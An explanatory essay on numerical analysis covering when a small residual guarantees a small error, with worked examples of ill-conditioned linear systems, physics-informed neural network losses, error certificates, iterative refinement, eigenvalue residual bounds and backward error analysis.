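# When a small residual means a small error, and when a checkable proxy misleads

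## Residuals and errors

In numerical analysis, the residual of a proposed answer is what is left over after substituting that answer into the equation it should satisfy. The error is the difference between the proposed answer and the true one. Computing the residual requires only the equation and the proposed answer, but computing the error also requires the true answer, which is usually unknown. So in practice people check the residual and hope that the error is small too. Sometimes a theorem justifies this hope, but in other cases the error is large even though the residual is small. Engineers face a similar problem when they judge a neural network by its training loss or a program by its tests, since they too check one thing to learn about another.

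### One equation, then several

The equation 5x = 10 has the solution x = 2. If someone proposes 1.9, then 5 × 1.9 = 9.5, so the residual is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 and the error is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. The equation 0.01x = 0.02 has the same solution. If someone proposes 1, the residual is 0.01, fifty times smaller than before, but the error is 1, ten times larger.

This is mostly a matter of units. Multiplying both sides of the second equation by 100 raises the residual to 1 without changing the answer. Dividing the residual by the size of the right-hand side removes this effect. The relative residual is 0.01/0.02, or 50%, and the relative error is 1/2, also 50%. The two percentages always agree for a single linear equation, but they can differ by a factor of millions when there are two or more unknowns.

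A system of linear equations can be written as Ax = b, where the matrix A is a square table of coefficients, x is the list (or vector) of unknowns and b is the list of right-hand sides. If z is a proposed answer, the residual is r = b − Az and the error is x − z. Both are vectors, so calling either one small requires a norm, a rule that gives a vector a single size. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Which of two residuals is smaller can depend on the norm. The residual (3, 3) is smaller than (4, 0) in the maximum norm (3 against 4) but larger in the Euclidean norm (about 4.24 against 4).

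Double bars stand for a norm, as in ‖r‖. The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which multiplying by A can stretch a vector. For the maximum norm, ‖A‖ equals the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A (course text *Error bounds for linear algebra, condition numbers, matrix norms, etc*, 2025).

Suppose that A has an inverse A⁻¹, the matrix that undoes multiplication by A. Then two lines connect the residual to the error:

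r = b − Az = Ax − Az = A(x − z),

x − z = A⁻¹r.

The error x − z equals A⁻¹r, so ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖. This makes ‖A⁻¹‖ a stability constant for the system, meaning a number C such that the error is at most C times the residual, each measured in a stated norm.

The same steps give a bound in percentages. From b = Ax comes ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖, and combining this with the inequality just found shows that the relative error is at most ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖ times the relative residual. Running the argument the other way, from ‖r‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x − z‖ and ‖x‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖b‖, gives a lower limit. A University of Arkansas teaching note, *The residual vector for Ax = b*, puts the two together:

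(1/κ) · ‖r‖/‖b‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ · ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖.

The number κ is the condition number of A. It is at least 1, and its value depends on the norm. Kahan (1966), in *Numerical Linear Algebra*, described it as the factor by which a relative change in b can be magnified in x, and called a matrix with a very large κ ill-conditioned. The textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* notes that some choices of b and r turn the upper bound into an equality, so no factor smaller than κ would work in every case. It also gives a rule of thumb that when the condition number is about 10^t, a computer loses roughly t digits of accuracy in solving the system.

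### Two small systems

Here is a mild case, with a matrix from the 2025 course text:

x₁ + (1/2)x₂ = 2

(1/2)x₁ + (1/3)x₂ = 7/6

The true answer is (1, 2). The larger absolute row sum is 1.5 for A and 18 for its inverse, so κ = 27 in the maximum norm. For the proposed answer (1.1, 1.9), the residual is (−0.05, −0.017), which is 2.5% of the right-hand side, so the bound puts the relative error between 0.09% and 67.5%. The actual error is 5%. An interval that wide is not much use by itself, but it shrinks in proportion to the residual. In the course text's computer solution of a slightly perturbed version of this system, the relative residual was about one part in a billion. The bound allowed a relative error of up to 29 parts in a billion, and the actual error was about 10 parts in a billion.

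The next system comes from *Conditioning and Numerical Stability* (2005), a help page for the mathematical software MATLAB:

0.780x₁ + 0.563x₂ = 0.217

0.913x₁ + 0.659x₂ = 0.254

Its true answer is (1, −1). The help page offers two proposals and invites the reader to compare their residuals.

| Proposed answer | Residual | Error | Relative residual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.999, −1.001) | (0.001343, 0.001572) | (0.001, 0.001) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
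| (0.341, −0.087) | (0.000001, 0) | (0.659, −0.913) | 0.0004% | 91% |

Anyone who chose the proposal with the smaller residual would choose the less accurate one. The residual of (0.341, −0.087) is more than 1,500 times smaller than the other proposal's, but its error is 913 times larger. This happens because the inverse of A has very large entries, 659,000 and −563,000 in the top row and −913,000 and 780,000 in the bottom row. Multiplying it by the residual (0.000001, 0) gives exactly (0.659, −0.913), the proposal's error. The condition number is about 2.7 million, so the upper bound allows a relative error of about 1,050% for this proposal. The bound is correct but too large to be useful.

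Each equation describes a straight line, and the true solution is the point where the lines cross. These two lines are so nearly parallel that a point can lie very close to both and still be far from the crossing. The chapter *Linear Equations* (2008), from Cleve Moler's textbook on computing with MATLAB, solves the same system on a hypothetical computer that keeps three digits. The result is (−0.443, 1.000). Both signs are wrong and the error is larger than the solution, yet both entries of the residual are below 0.001. The chapter acknowledges that its example is contrived and unlike most problems met in practice. Ordinary-looking coefficients can produce the same effect, however, as *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* shows with five equations built from the fractions 1/2 to 1/10.

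Statisticians use "residual" differently, to mean the observed value minus the value given by a fitted model. If a line fitted to some data gives 1.75 at a point where the measurement was 1.80, the residual is 0.05. This residual combines the model's faults with measurement noise, and a curve that passes through every data point has residuals of zero but may predict the next point poorly. The residual of an equation involves measurements only if the equation does. If Ax = b has exactly one solution, a residual of zero means that the answer is right.

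### When the unknown is a function

A differential equation is a condition on a function and its rates of change. For example, −u″(x) = f(x) for x between 0 and 1 describes the steady temperature u along a rod that receives heat at the rate f(x) at the point x. The second derivative u″ measures how sharply the graph of u bends. The solution is a function that gives the temperature at every point of the rod. The equation also needs boundary conditions, such as u(0) = u(1) = 0 for a rod with both ends at temperature zero. Without them, adding any straight line to a solution would give another solution, because a straight line does not bend. If the unknown function depends on several variables, such as position and time, and the condition involves its rates of change in them, the equation is a partial differential equation, or PDE.

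For a proposed function v, the residual −v″(x) − f(x) is a function with a value at each point of the rod, and there may also be a mismatch at the ends. The inequality for linear systems carries over. In *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) state that for any linear equation Lu = f whose operator L has an inverse, the error is at most ‖L⁻¹‖ times the size of the residual, in compatible norms. They warn that the inequality's meaning in a given case depends on sampling, the treatment of the boundary, stability and discretisation (replacing a continuous problem with a finite one).

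A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a neural network trained to make such a residual small. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it serves as the proposed function v. Because v is a formula, a computer can differentiate it without approximation. The loss is the average of the squared residual over a set of chosen points, called collocation points, plus a penalty for any mismatch at the boundary. Training, which does not use the true solution, changes the parameters in many small steps that tend to lower the loss.

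Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, give a version small enough to follow in full. The equation is −u″(x) = π² sin(πx) with both ends at zero, and its solution is sin(πx). The network has 97 parameters, the 50 collocation points are evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99, and the loss is

(1/50) · Σ(−v″(xᵢ) − π² sin(πxᵢ))² + 10 · (v(0)² + v(1)²).

After 10,000 steps the loss was 0.00037. On a fine grid the network differed from sin(πx) by at most 0.0009, so here a small residual went with a small error. The error could be measured only because the equation has a known solution. For an equation without one, only the loss would be available, and the loss is an average. According to *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a smaller value means that the network satisfies the equations more accurately "on average, over the region sampled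 by the collocation points".

### Proxies and certificates

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons et al., 2026) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to conflate when they report a low loss. The training error is the residual at the collocation points, the residual error is the residual over the whole domain, and the solution error is the distance from the true solution. Users want a small solution error, but the computer reduces the training error. The training error therefore acts as a proxy, which is a checkable quantity that people use in place of the true error, whether or not a bound links the two. The share of tests that a program passes is likewise a proxy for its correctness.

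A certificate is a checkable quantity together with a proved bound from it to the error or another quantity of interest. The small PINN above can have one. Howard and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges that are sure to contain the exact value, to show that the residual is at most 0.077 everywhere on the interval. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) gives a bound on the error. For this kind of equation on an interval of length L, the error is at most L²/8 times the largest residual, plus the largest mismatch at the ends. Here L = 1, so the residual contributes at most 0.077/8, or about 0.0096. The loss of 0.00037 includes ten times the sum of the squared mismatches, so the mismatch at each end is at most about 0.0061. The network's error is therefore at most about 0.016 everywhere, ignoring rounding in the reported loss. This bound is pessimistic,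 at about seventeen times the deviation seen on the grid, but it doesn't require knowing the exact solution, sin(πx).

The factor L²/8 comes from a proof about the equation and does not depend on the network. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) argues that a bound becomes a certificate only once its constants are known independently of the residual. A constant estimated by comparing residuals with errors in past cases may be a useful guide, but it is not rigorous and may fail in the next case.

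Whether a small residual supports a claim about the error then comes down to four questions.

1. **Is the problem well-posed?** It must have exactly one solution, and the solution must change continuously with the data. For the rod without boundary conditions, two functions that are far apart can both have a residual of zero, and no constant can turn that zero into a bound on the error.
2. **How large is the stability constant?** In the maximum norm it is 1/8 for the rod with its ends held at exactly zero, and about 1.7 million for the MATLAB system.
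3. **Does the norm match?** The factor 1/8 multiplies the largest residual anywhere on the rod. A PINN's loss contains a mean of squares, which can be tiny even if the residual is large on a short stretch.
4. **Does the check cover every point?** For two linear equations, two numbers are the entire residual. The PINN's loss used 50 points out of a continuum, and without the interval computation nothing would have ruled out a large residual between them.

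## How much error a small residual can hide in a linear system

The inequality ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖ puts a ceiling on the error but does not determine it. Two proposed answers can leave residuals of the same size and still differ greatly in accuracy. *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system*, a University of Colorado teaching page, has a system small enough to show why:

(1/2)x₁ + (1/3)x₂ + (1/4)x₃ + (1/5)x₄ + (1/6)x₅ = 0.882

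(1/3)x₁ + (1/4)x₂ + (1/5)x₃ + (1/6)x₄ + (1/7)x₅ = 0.744

(1/4)x₁ + (1/5)x₂ + (1/6)x₃ + (1/7)x₄ + (1/8)x₅ = 0.618

(1/5)x₁ + (1/6)x₂ + (1/7)x₃ + (1/8)x₄ + (1/9)x₅ = 0.521

(1/6)x₁ + (1/7)x₂ + (1/8)x₃ + (1/9)x₄ + (1/10)x₅ = 0.447

The table compares the true answer with two proposals, P and Q. P is the page's own proposal, and its residual b − Az is (0.00001, −0.00001, 0.00001, −0.00001, 0.00001). All five entries of Q's residual are 0.00001.

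| Unknown | True value | Proposal P | Error of P | Proposal Q | Error of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −2.52 | −2.9067 | 0.3867 | −2.5203 | 0.0003 |
| x₂ | 5.04 | 9.4542 | −4.4142 | 5.0442 | −0.0042 |
| x₃ | 2.52 | −12.4152 | 14.9352 | 2.5032 | 0.0168 |
| x₄ | 7.56 | 26.9892 | −19.4292 | 7.5852 | −0.0252 |
| x₅ | −10.08 | −18.6606 | 8.5806 | −10.0926 | 0.0126 |

P satisfies every equation to within 0.00001, but it gives the third unknown as about −12.4 when the true value is 2.52. Q satisfies the equations no better, yet its largest error is 771 times smaller than P's.

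### Why the signs matter

The error is A⁻¹r, so each row of the inverse gives the error in one unknown. The first row is (450, −4,200, 12,600, −15,120, 6,300). Multiplying it by P's residual, entry by entry, gives the error in x₁:

0.0045 + 0.042 + 0.126 + 0.1512 + 0.063 = 0.3867.

The signs of the residual alternate in step with the signs of the row, so all five contributions are positive. With Q's residual, the same five numbers nearly cancel:

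0.0045 − 0.042 + 0.126 − 0.1512 + 0.063 = 0.0003.

Every row of this inverse has alternating signs, as does P's residual, so the contributions to each of the five unknowns add instead of cancelling. The fourth row has the largest entries, and its absolute values sum to 1,942,920. That sum is ‖A⁻¹‖ in the maximum norm. Multiplying it by 0.00001 gives 19.4292, which equals P's largest error and is the largest error possible when no residual entry exceeds 0.00001 in absolute value.

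At the other extreme, shifting all five unknowns by 0.0000069 also leaves a residual whose largest entry is 0.00001. The largest possible error for a residual of this size is therefore about 2.8 million times the smallest, and this ratio is the condition number.

Errors on the scale of P's are common. Five residual entries of size 0.00001 can have 32 different sign patterns. In 28 of them the fourth unknown is wrong by more than 3, and in 20 of those it is wrong by more than 7. Q's pattern, with all five signs positive, is one of the few that cause little error.

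P's relative residual is about 0.0011%, so the upper half of the two-sided bound allows a relative error of about 3,200%, but the actual error is 193%. The difference comes from b. *The Influence of the Right-Hand Side on the Accuracy of Linear System Solution*, by Banoczi, Chiu and colleagues, replaces κ with ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖b‖/‖x‖, which lies between 1 and κ and depends on the direction of b. Here it is about 170,000 instead of 2.8 million, which gives a bound of exactly 193% for P. However, this bound requires ‖x‖, so in practice one has to use the size of the computed answer instead.

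### The geometry

The error vectors of Euclidean length 1 form a sphere. Multiplying them by A turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of A. For the five-equation matrix, they are about 1.06, 0.082, 0.0034, 0.000074 and 0.00000069. The condition number in the Euclidean norm is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here about 1.5 million.

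Multiplying by A shrinks an error along the direction of the smallest singular value almost to zero, so the error leaves almost no residual. In the MATLAB system of two nearly parallel lines, this is the direction along the lines. A⁻¹, which converts a residual back to an error, stretches a residual in the corresponding direction by a factor of 1.45 million. For the five equations, that direction is roughly (0.01, −0.17, 0.57, −0.74, 0.33). P's residual has 81% of its length in that direction, and Q's has about 0.1%.

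If a residual in n dimensions points in a random direction, then on average a fraction 1/n of its squared length lies along the worst direction, the one that produces the largest error. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least 1/√n of the worst case. With 1,000 unknowns, that reduces the error by a factor of at most about 32, which is small beside a condition number in the millions. A random error in the answer, however, usually has a sizeable component along the directions the matrix stretches most, so it leaves a residual large enough to notice. The dangerous answers are those that a method has selected for their small residuals, which is what solvers are built to produce.

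Real solvers vary in how close they come to the worst case. Banoczi and colleagues used two standard methods, Gaussian elimination and QR factorization, to solve systems with sixteen matrices in arithmetic with about seven digits. The matrices had condition numbers between 10⁵ and 10⁷. For one system with 40 unknowns, QR gave a relative error of about 10%, compared with a bound of 60% computed from its residual. Elimination gave an error of 0.03% on the same system, compared with a bound of 8%. For several matrices, the errors from QR were of the same order as the bound, so the team judged the bound realistic.

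### Distance to a singular matrix

A square matrix A is singular if it has no inverse, in which case Ax = b has either no solution or infinitely many. Rump (1999), in *Ill-Conditionedness Needs Not Be Componentwise Near to Ill-Posedness for Least Squares Problems*, recalls the standard result that the smallest change that makes A singular has a Euclidean norm equal to A's smallest singular value. Dividing this norm by ‖A‖ gives exactly 1/κ, where κ is the condition number of A. A large condition number therefore means that A is close, relative to its size, to a singular matrix.

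For the five equations, changing every coefficient by less than 0.0000004 can make A singular. Someone who knows the coefficients only to within 0.0000005 cannot rule out that the system is singular, and computing more digits of the solution would not help.

The way we measure distance to singularity matters, though. Rump gives a matrix with rows (1, e, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, e), where e is small. Replacing both entries e with zero makes it singular, so it is very ill-conditioned in the usual sense. But its determinant is 2e, a sum of two terms with the same sign, and changing each entry by less than 100% cannot make it zero. If the zeros are exact and the other entries are known to within 1%, say, the ordinary condition number exaggerates the danger that the matrix is singular.

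### How software estimates conditioning

Computing κ exactly requires ‖A⁻¹‖, and *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) notes that computing a condition number usually takes as much work as solving the problem itself. Most software therefore estimates it. After Gaussian elimination has split A into two triangular factors, solving another system with the same matrix takes little extra work. An estimator solves Ay = v for a few chosen vectors v and uses the largest ratio ‖y‖/‖v‖ to estimate ‖A⁻¹‖. *Bounds for the Matrix Condition Number* says such estimates take little computation and are usually good to an order of magnitude. In the statistical language R, the function kappa() returns an estimate unless the user asks for the exact value, according to R Documentation's *Compute or Estimate the Condition Number of a Matrix*.

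Apart from rounding, an estimate of this kind can be too low but not too high. For the five equations, trying the vector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) gives the exact value, 1,942,920, while trying (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gives only 2,520. Good estimators use each result to choose the next vector, which makes an underestimate like the second one unlikely but not impossible.

For very large matrices, even the factors may be impractical to compute. Avron, Druinsky and Toledo (2013), in *Spectral Condition-Number Estimation of Large Sparse Matrices*, choose a solution x, compute b = Ax, and then run an iterative solver as if x were unknown. Because they know x, they can measure the error directly. The error tends to concentrate in the direction of the smallest singular value, so the ratio of residual to error estimates that value.

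### When the computed residual is zero

A residual of zero guarantees the right answer only if the residual is computed exactly. A computer rounds each multiplication and subtraction, so it can print a residual of zero when the exact residual is not zero.

Rump (2018), in *Linear Systems in Matlab with Zero Residual*, collected systems for which this happens. MATLAB's default arithmetic, double precision, carries about 16 significant digits, and the condition numbers of these systems lie above 10¹⁶. One of them is

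64,919,121x₁ − 159,018,721x₂ = 1

41,869,520.5x₁ − 102,558,961x₂ = 0.

The true answer is (205,117,922, 83,739,041). The 2012a release of MATLAB returned about (106,000,000, 43,300,000), roughly half the correct values, and computed a residual of exactly zero. With those values, both products in the first equation are close to 6.9 × 10¹⁵. Double-precision numbers of that size are 1 apart, so rounding can hide a discrepancy as large as the right-hand side. The exact residual had a Euclidean length of at least 0.26, more than a quarter of the length of b, because ‖A⁻¹‖ is about 409 million and the error is about 107 million.

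The table gives the last unknown for three of the systems. The computed residual was zero in every row.

| System | MATLAB release | Computed value | True value | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equations | 2012a | 0.43 × 10⁸ | 0.84 × 10⁸ | No |
| 3 equations | 2012a | 1.72 × 10¹⁰ | 3.36 × 10¹⁰ | No |
| 3 equations | 2017b | 1.72 × 10¹⁰ | 3.36 × 10¹⁰ | Yes |
| 5 equations | 2012a | 16.0 × 10⁹ | −229.8 × 10⁹ | Yes |
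| 5 equations | 2017b | −24.1 × 10⁹ | −229.8 × 10⁹ | Yes |

For the last system, the two releases gave answers with opposite signs in every unknown, about 14 and 10 times too small, and each had a computed residual of zero. Rump stresses that this would not surprise a specialist and is not peculiar to MATLAB, since each answer exactly solves a system within rounding error of the original. Users may not realize that a matrix is too close to singular to expect an accurate answer, because they do not know the condition number beforehand and every condition estimator fails on some matrices. For someone who relies on the output, the missing warnings are therefore a more serious problem than the inaccuracy.

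### Iterative refinement

If r is known accurately, it can be used to improve the answer as well as to check it. The error d = x − z satisfies Ad = r, so one can solve this second system for d and add the result to z. Iterative refinement repeats three steps:

1. Compute r = b − Az, preferably with extra digits.
2. Solve Ad = r with the factors already in hand.
3. Replace z with z + d.

The second step is inexact too, but it only has to be roughly right. Suppose each computed correction is within 10% of the true one. Proposal P's largest error is about 19.4, so one pass leaves an error of at most about 1.9, and the next leaves at most about 0.19. The error stops shrinking when errors in computing the residual, or in storing the answer, become as large as the corrections.

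The numerical analyst James Wilkinson and his colleagues used refinement as early as 1948. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, gives 3nuκ < 1 as Wilkinson's condition for it to work, where n is the number of unknowns and u is the largest relative error in rounding one number. If this holds and the residual is computed with twice the working precision, the relative error falls to about u. For the five equations, the condition requires u below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Single precision, with u about 6 × 10⁻⁸, narrowly misses this, but double precision, with u about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, meets it easily.

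In *Accelerating the Solution of Linear Systems by Iterative Refinement in Three Precisions*, Carson and Higham (2017) prove that the accuracy of the solves controls how fast the error shrinks, while the precision of the residual helps to set the accuracy finally reached. A computer can therefore do the time-consuming elimination in half precision, with only three or four digits, and obtain an answer accurate to single precision. This works if it computes the residuals in double precision and the condition number is no more than about 10⁴. If it solves for the corrections with GMRES, an iterative method that here uses the half-precision factors as a guide, the limit rises to about 10⁸.

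Solving a linear system in low-precision arithmetic and then refining the solution to double-precision accuracy saves a great deal of time. According to Carson, the supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on a benchmark that requires double precision throughout, and its effective speed rises to 16.7 × 10¹⁸ when the rules allow this method.

Refinement can also correct the answer an unstable solver gives for a well-conditioned system. Rump reports a system of 65 equations with a condition number of only 29.5, whose unknowns all equal 1. MATLAB 2012a returned −93 for one of them without a warning, because numbers grew by a factor of about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ during elimination. An error this large with such a small condition number implies a relative residual of at least 40%, so checking the residual would have exposed it. One refinement step in ordinary double precision reduced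 the error to about 10⁻¹⁵.

Refinement doesn't help the zero-residual systems. If the computed r is zero, then d is zero and the answer doesn't change. Extra digits would reveal the true residual, but with κ near 10¹⁷ the double-precision solve for d is also unreliable, so the whole calculation would need more digits. Refinement also can't correct errors in the data, because it solves the system as stored in the computer. If the right-hand sides of the five equations came from measurements accurate to 0.00001, P would fit those measurements as well as the true answer does.

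### Residuals for eigenvalues

A number λ is an eigenvalue of a square matrix A if some nonzero vector v, called an eigenvector, satisfies Av = λv. Engineers use eigenvalues to find the frequencies at which a structure vibrates. For a guess μ and a vector v of Euclidean length 1, the residual is Av − μv, and the error is the distance from μ to the nearest eigenvalue.

A matrix is symmetric if swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. For a real symmetric matrix, the error is never larger than the norm of the residual. The proof is short. Such a matrix has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, qₙ of length 1, so v = c₁q₁ + … + cₙqₙ, where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Then

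‖Av − μv‖² = Σ cᵢ²(λᵢ − μ)²,

which is a weighted average of the squared distances from μ to the eigenvalues. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest member.

The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 3. For the approximate eigenvector v = (0.8, 0.6) and the eigenvalue estimate μ = 2.96, the residual Av − μv is (−0.168, 0.224). Its norm is 0.28, so there must be an eigenvalue between 2.68 and 3.24. The actual error is only 0.04. This estimate is the Rayleigh quotient of v, the number that makes the residual as small as possible for that vector. The error of a Rayleigh quotient is at most the squared residual norm divided by the distance from μ to the nearest other eigenvalue. Here that bound is 0.28²/1.96 = 0.04, which equals the actual error. Haas and Nakatsukasa derive bounds with the same quadratic behaviour for methods that approximate several eigenvalues at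 once.

The five-equation matrix is symmetric, so the bound applies to it with a constant of 1. A residual of 0.00001 therefore puts the guessed eigenvalue within 0.00001 of a true one. In Ax = b, a residual with entries of that size can accompany an error of 19, because conditioning depends on the problem as well as the matrix. The bound covers only the eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues nearly coincide, the approximate eigenvector v can have a tiny residual and still lie midway between their eigenvectors.

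Without symmetry the guarantee can fail badly. The 30-by-30 Jordan block with ones just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has 0 as its only eigenvalue. Multiplying a vector by this matrix moves each entry up one place and puts a zero at the bottom. In the vector v = (1, 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2²⁹), each entry is half the one before, so the multiplication halves every entry except the last, which becomes 0 instead of 1/2³⁰. For the eigenvalue guess μ = 1/2, the residual therefore has a single nonzero entry, −1/2³⁰, or about −9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rescaling v to length 1 reduces the residual norm to about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The error in the eigenvalue is 0.5, some 600 million times larger.

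A smaller residual does little to limit the error. The same construction leaves a residual of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ with μ = 0.3, near the limit of double precision, and about 10⁻³⁰ with μ = 0.1.

The proof for symmetric matrices fails here because it needs a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Matrices that have one are called normal, and the bound holds for all of them. The Jordan block is far from normal, since all its eigenvectors lie along (1, 0, …, 0). Embree (2017), in *Pseudospectra*, proves that some unit vector gives a guess μ a residual below ε exactly when μ is an eigenvalue of some matrix A + E with ‖E‖ < ε. For a normal matrix, these guesses fill discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. For the Jordan block with ε = 10⁻⁹, they include every number within 1/2 of zero. Changing the zero in the bottom-left corner to 1/2³⁰ moves all 30 eigenvalues from 0 to a circle of radius 1/2.

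Many matrices fall between these extremes, with a full set of eigenvectors that are not perpendicular. The Bauer–Fike theorem bounds the error by κ(V) times the residual, where κ(V) is the condition number of the matrix V whose columns are the eigenvectors. This factor is 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 and grows as they become closer to parallel. For a single eigenvalue, Netlib's *Error Bound for Computed Eigenvalues* gives a finer estimate, valid when the residuals are small. It also uses the residual of an approximate left eigenvector. An exact left eigenvector is a row vector y with yA = λy. If y and the right eigenvector v are exact and have length 1, the factor is 1/|yv|. For the Jordan block, y = (0, …, 0, 1) and v = (1, 0, …, 0), so yv = 0 and the factor is infinite.

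## Backward error and the case for trusting the residual

Rump's zero-residual systems produced badly wrong answers, but each answer exactly solved another system within rounding error of the original. Numerical analysts often judge a solver by the backward error of its answer, which is the smallest change to the problem that makes the answer exactly right. *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) contrasts it with the forward error, another name for the ordinary error.

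### Finding the nearest problem

For a linear system Ax = b and a proposed answer z, suppose that changes ΔA and Δb make z exact:

(A + ΔA)z = b + Δb, with ‖ΔA‖ ≤ ε‖A‖ and ‖Δb‖ ≤ ε‖b‖.

The backward error η(z) is the smallest ε for which such changes exist. In 1967 J. L. Rigal and J. Gaches published a formula for it:

η(z) = ‖r‖ / (‖A‖ ‖z‖ + ‖b‖), where r = b − Az.

*Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* points out that every quantity in this formula is computable. Neither the true answer nor A⁻¹ appears in it.

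One half of the proof takes a line. Rearranging the first equation gives r = ΔA z − Δb, so ‖r‖ is at most ε(‖A‖ ‖z‖ + ‖b‖), and no ε smaller than the formula's value can work. For the other half, Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, give changes that attain this value. They split r into two shares, in proportion to ‖A‖ ‖z‖ and ‖b‖. In the Euclidean norm the changes are

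θ = ‖A‖ ‖z‖ / (‖A‖ ‖z‖ + ‖b‖), ΔA = θ r zᵀ/‖z‖², Δb = −(1 − θ)r,

where r zᵀ is the matrix with rᵢzⱼ in row i and column j. Multiplying ΔA by z gives θr, so (A + ΔA)z = b − r + θr = b + Δb. In the maximum norm, the whole change to A goes into the column that multiplies the largest entry of z.

The MATLAB system of two nearly parallel lines shows how small the changes can be. Its proposed answer (0.341, −0.087) had an error of 91% and a residual of (0.000001, 0). Here ‖A‖ = 1.572, ‖z‖ = 0.341 and ‖b‖ = 0.254, so the backward error is about 1.3 parts per million. The construction leaves the second equation alone and changes the first from 0.780x₁ + 0.563x₂ = 0.217 to

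0.78000199x₁ + 0.563x₂ = 0.21699968.

The proposed answer solves the new system exactly, apart from the rounding of the printed digits.

Backward error can also be tiny when the relative residual is not. In Rump's two-equation system, the exact residual was more than a quarter the length of b. But ‖A‖ ‖z‖ is about 2 × 10¹⁶, so even a residual the length of b would give a backward error of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. With numbers that large, just rounding the true answer can leave a sizeable residual.

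*What Is Backward Error?* gives a rule of thumb that the relative forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. The condition number is a property of the problem, so a solver can affect only the backward error, which depends on the computed answer. For the MATLAB system, the backward error is tiny, so the 91% error comes from the conditioning.

### Wilkinson's argument

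In his Turing Award lecture, James Wilkinson (1970), who did most to develop this way of judging answers, recalled solving twelve equations by Gaussian elimination during the Second World War. He used a desk calculator and worked to ten figures. Elimination left an equation for the last unknown with a coefficient of only about 0.00004, so he expected at most six correct figures. But when he substituted his answer into the original equations, all twelve matched their right-hand sides to ten figures. He told his supervisor that he had "the exact solution" for a right-hand side that differed only in the tenth figure.

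According to Hammarling and Higham, later work on eigenvalues led Wilkinson to a general method. If v has length 1 and r = Av − μv, then (A − r vᵀ)v = μv. The guess μ is therefore an exact eigenvalue of a matrix whose distance from A is ‖r‖.

The case for accepting such answers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The data are uncertain, because someone measured or rounded them or because the model is approximate.
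2. The answer exactly solves a problem whose data lie within that uncertainty.
3. Therefore no one can ask more of the solver, since nothing in the data favours the original problem over the nearby one.

In *A survey of error analysis of matrix algorithms*, Wilkinson (1968) saw the advantage of backward analysis as making the solver's errors comparable to errors in the data. Fillion (2011), in *Backward Error Analysis as a Model of Computation for Numerical Methods*, extends the idea to differential equations and argues that people should be able to analyse numerical errors in the same terms as physical and modelling errors. An engineer who knows how much a 1% error in a beam's stiffness matters can then judge a solver's error in the same way.

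The argument can even be a reason to prefer the less accurate of two answers. Suppose the coefficients and right-hand sides of the MATLAB system are measurements rounded to three decimals, so each may be off by up to 0.0005. In 1964, Werner Oettli and William Prager published a test for whether a proposed solution z exactly solves some system within those limits. It passes if and only if the size of the residual in each equation is at most 0.0005 × (|z₁| + |z₂| + 1).

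| Proposed answer | Error in the system as printed | Residuals | Largest residual allowed | Within the data's uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.999, −1.001) | 0.1% | 0.001343 and 0.001572 | 0.0015 | No, narrowly |
| (0.341, −0.087) | 91% | 0.000001 and 0 | 0.000714 | Yes |

Someone who has only the rounded data can rule out the first proposal but not the second. They also have no reason to prefer (1, −1), the true solution of the printed system, to the second proposal, because the system with unrounded coefficients could have a very different solution.

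A small backward error is also a practical goal because solvers can achieve it. In *Towards Universal Convergence of Backward Error in Linear System Solvers*, Dereziński, Nakatsukasa and Rebrova (2026) note that rounding generally prevents a solver from making the forward error, or even the relative residual, as small as the rounding unit. The most robust methods do achieve a backward error of that size. They therefore describe a small backward error as "arguably the only sensible goal in finite precision".

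They also prove that one of the simplest iterative methods reduces the backward error at a rate that does not depend on the condition number. The result holds for positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. Richardson iteration starts from x₀ = 0 and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (b − Axₖ)/‖A‖.

After k steps, the backward error is at most 1/k. Let λ be an eigenvalue of A and let t = λ/‖A‖, which lies between 0 and 1. Along the corresponding eigenvector, the residual is (1 − t)ᵏ times the component of b, and ‖A‖xₖ is 1 + (1 − t) + … + (1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ times the same component. This sum has k terms, each at least (1 − t)ᵏ, so the residual is at most 1/k the size of ‖A‖xₖ. This holds along every eigenvector, and the eigenvectors are perpendicular, so ‖r‖ is at most ‖A‖ ‖xₖ‖/k.

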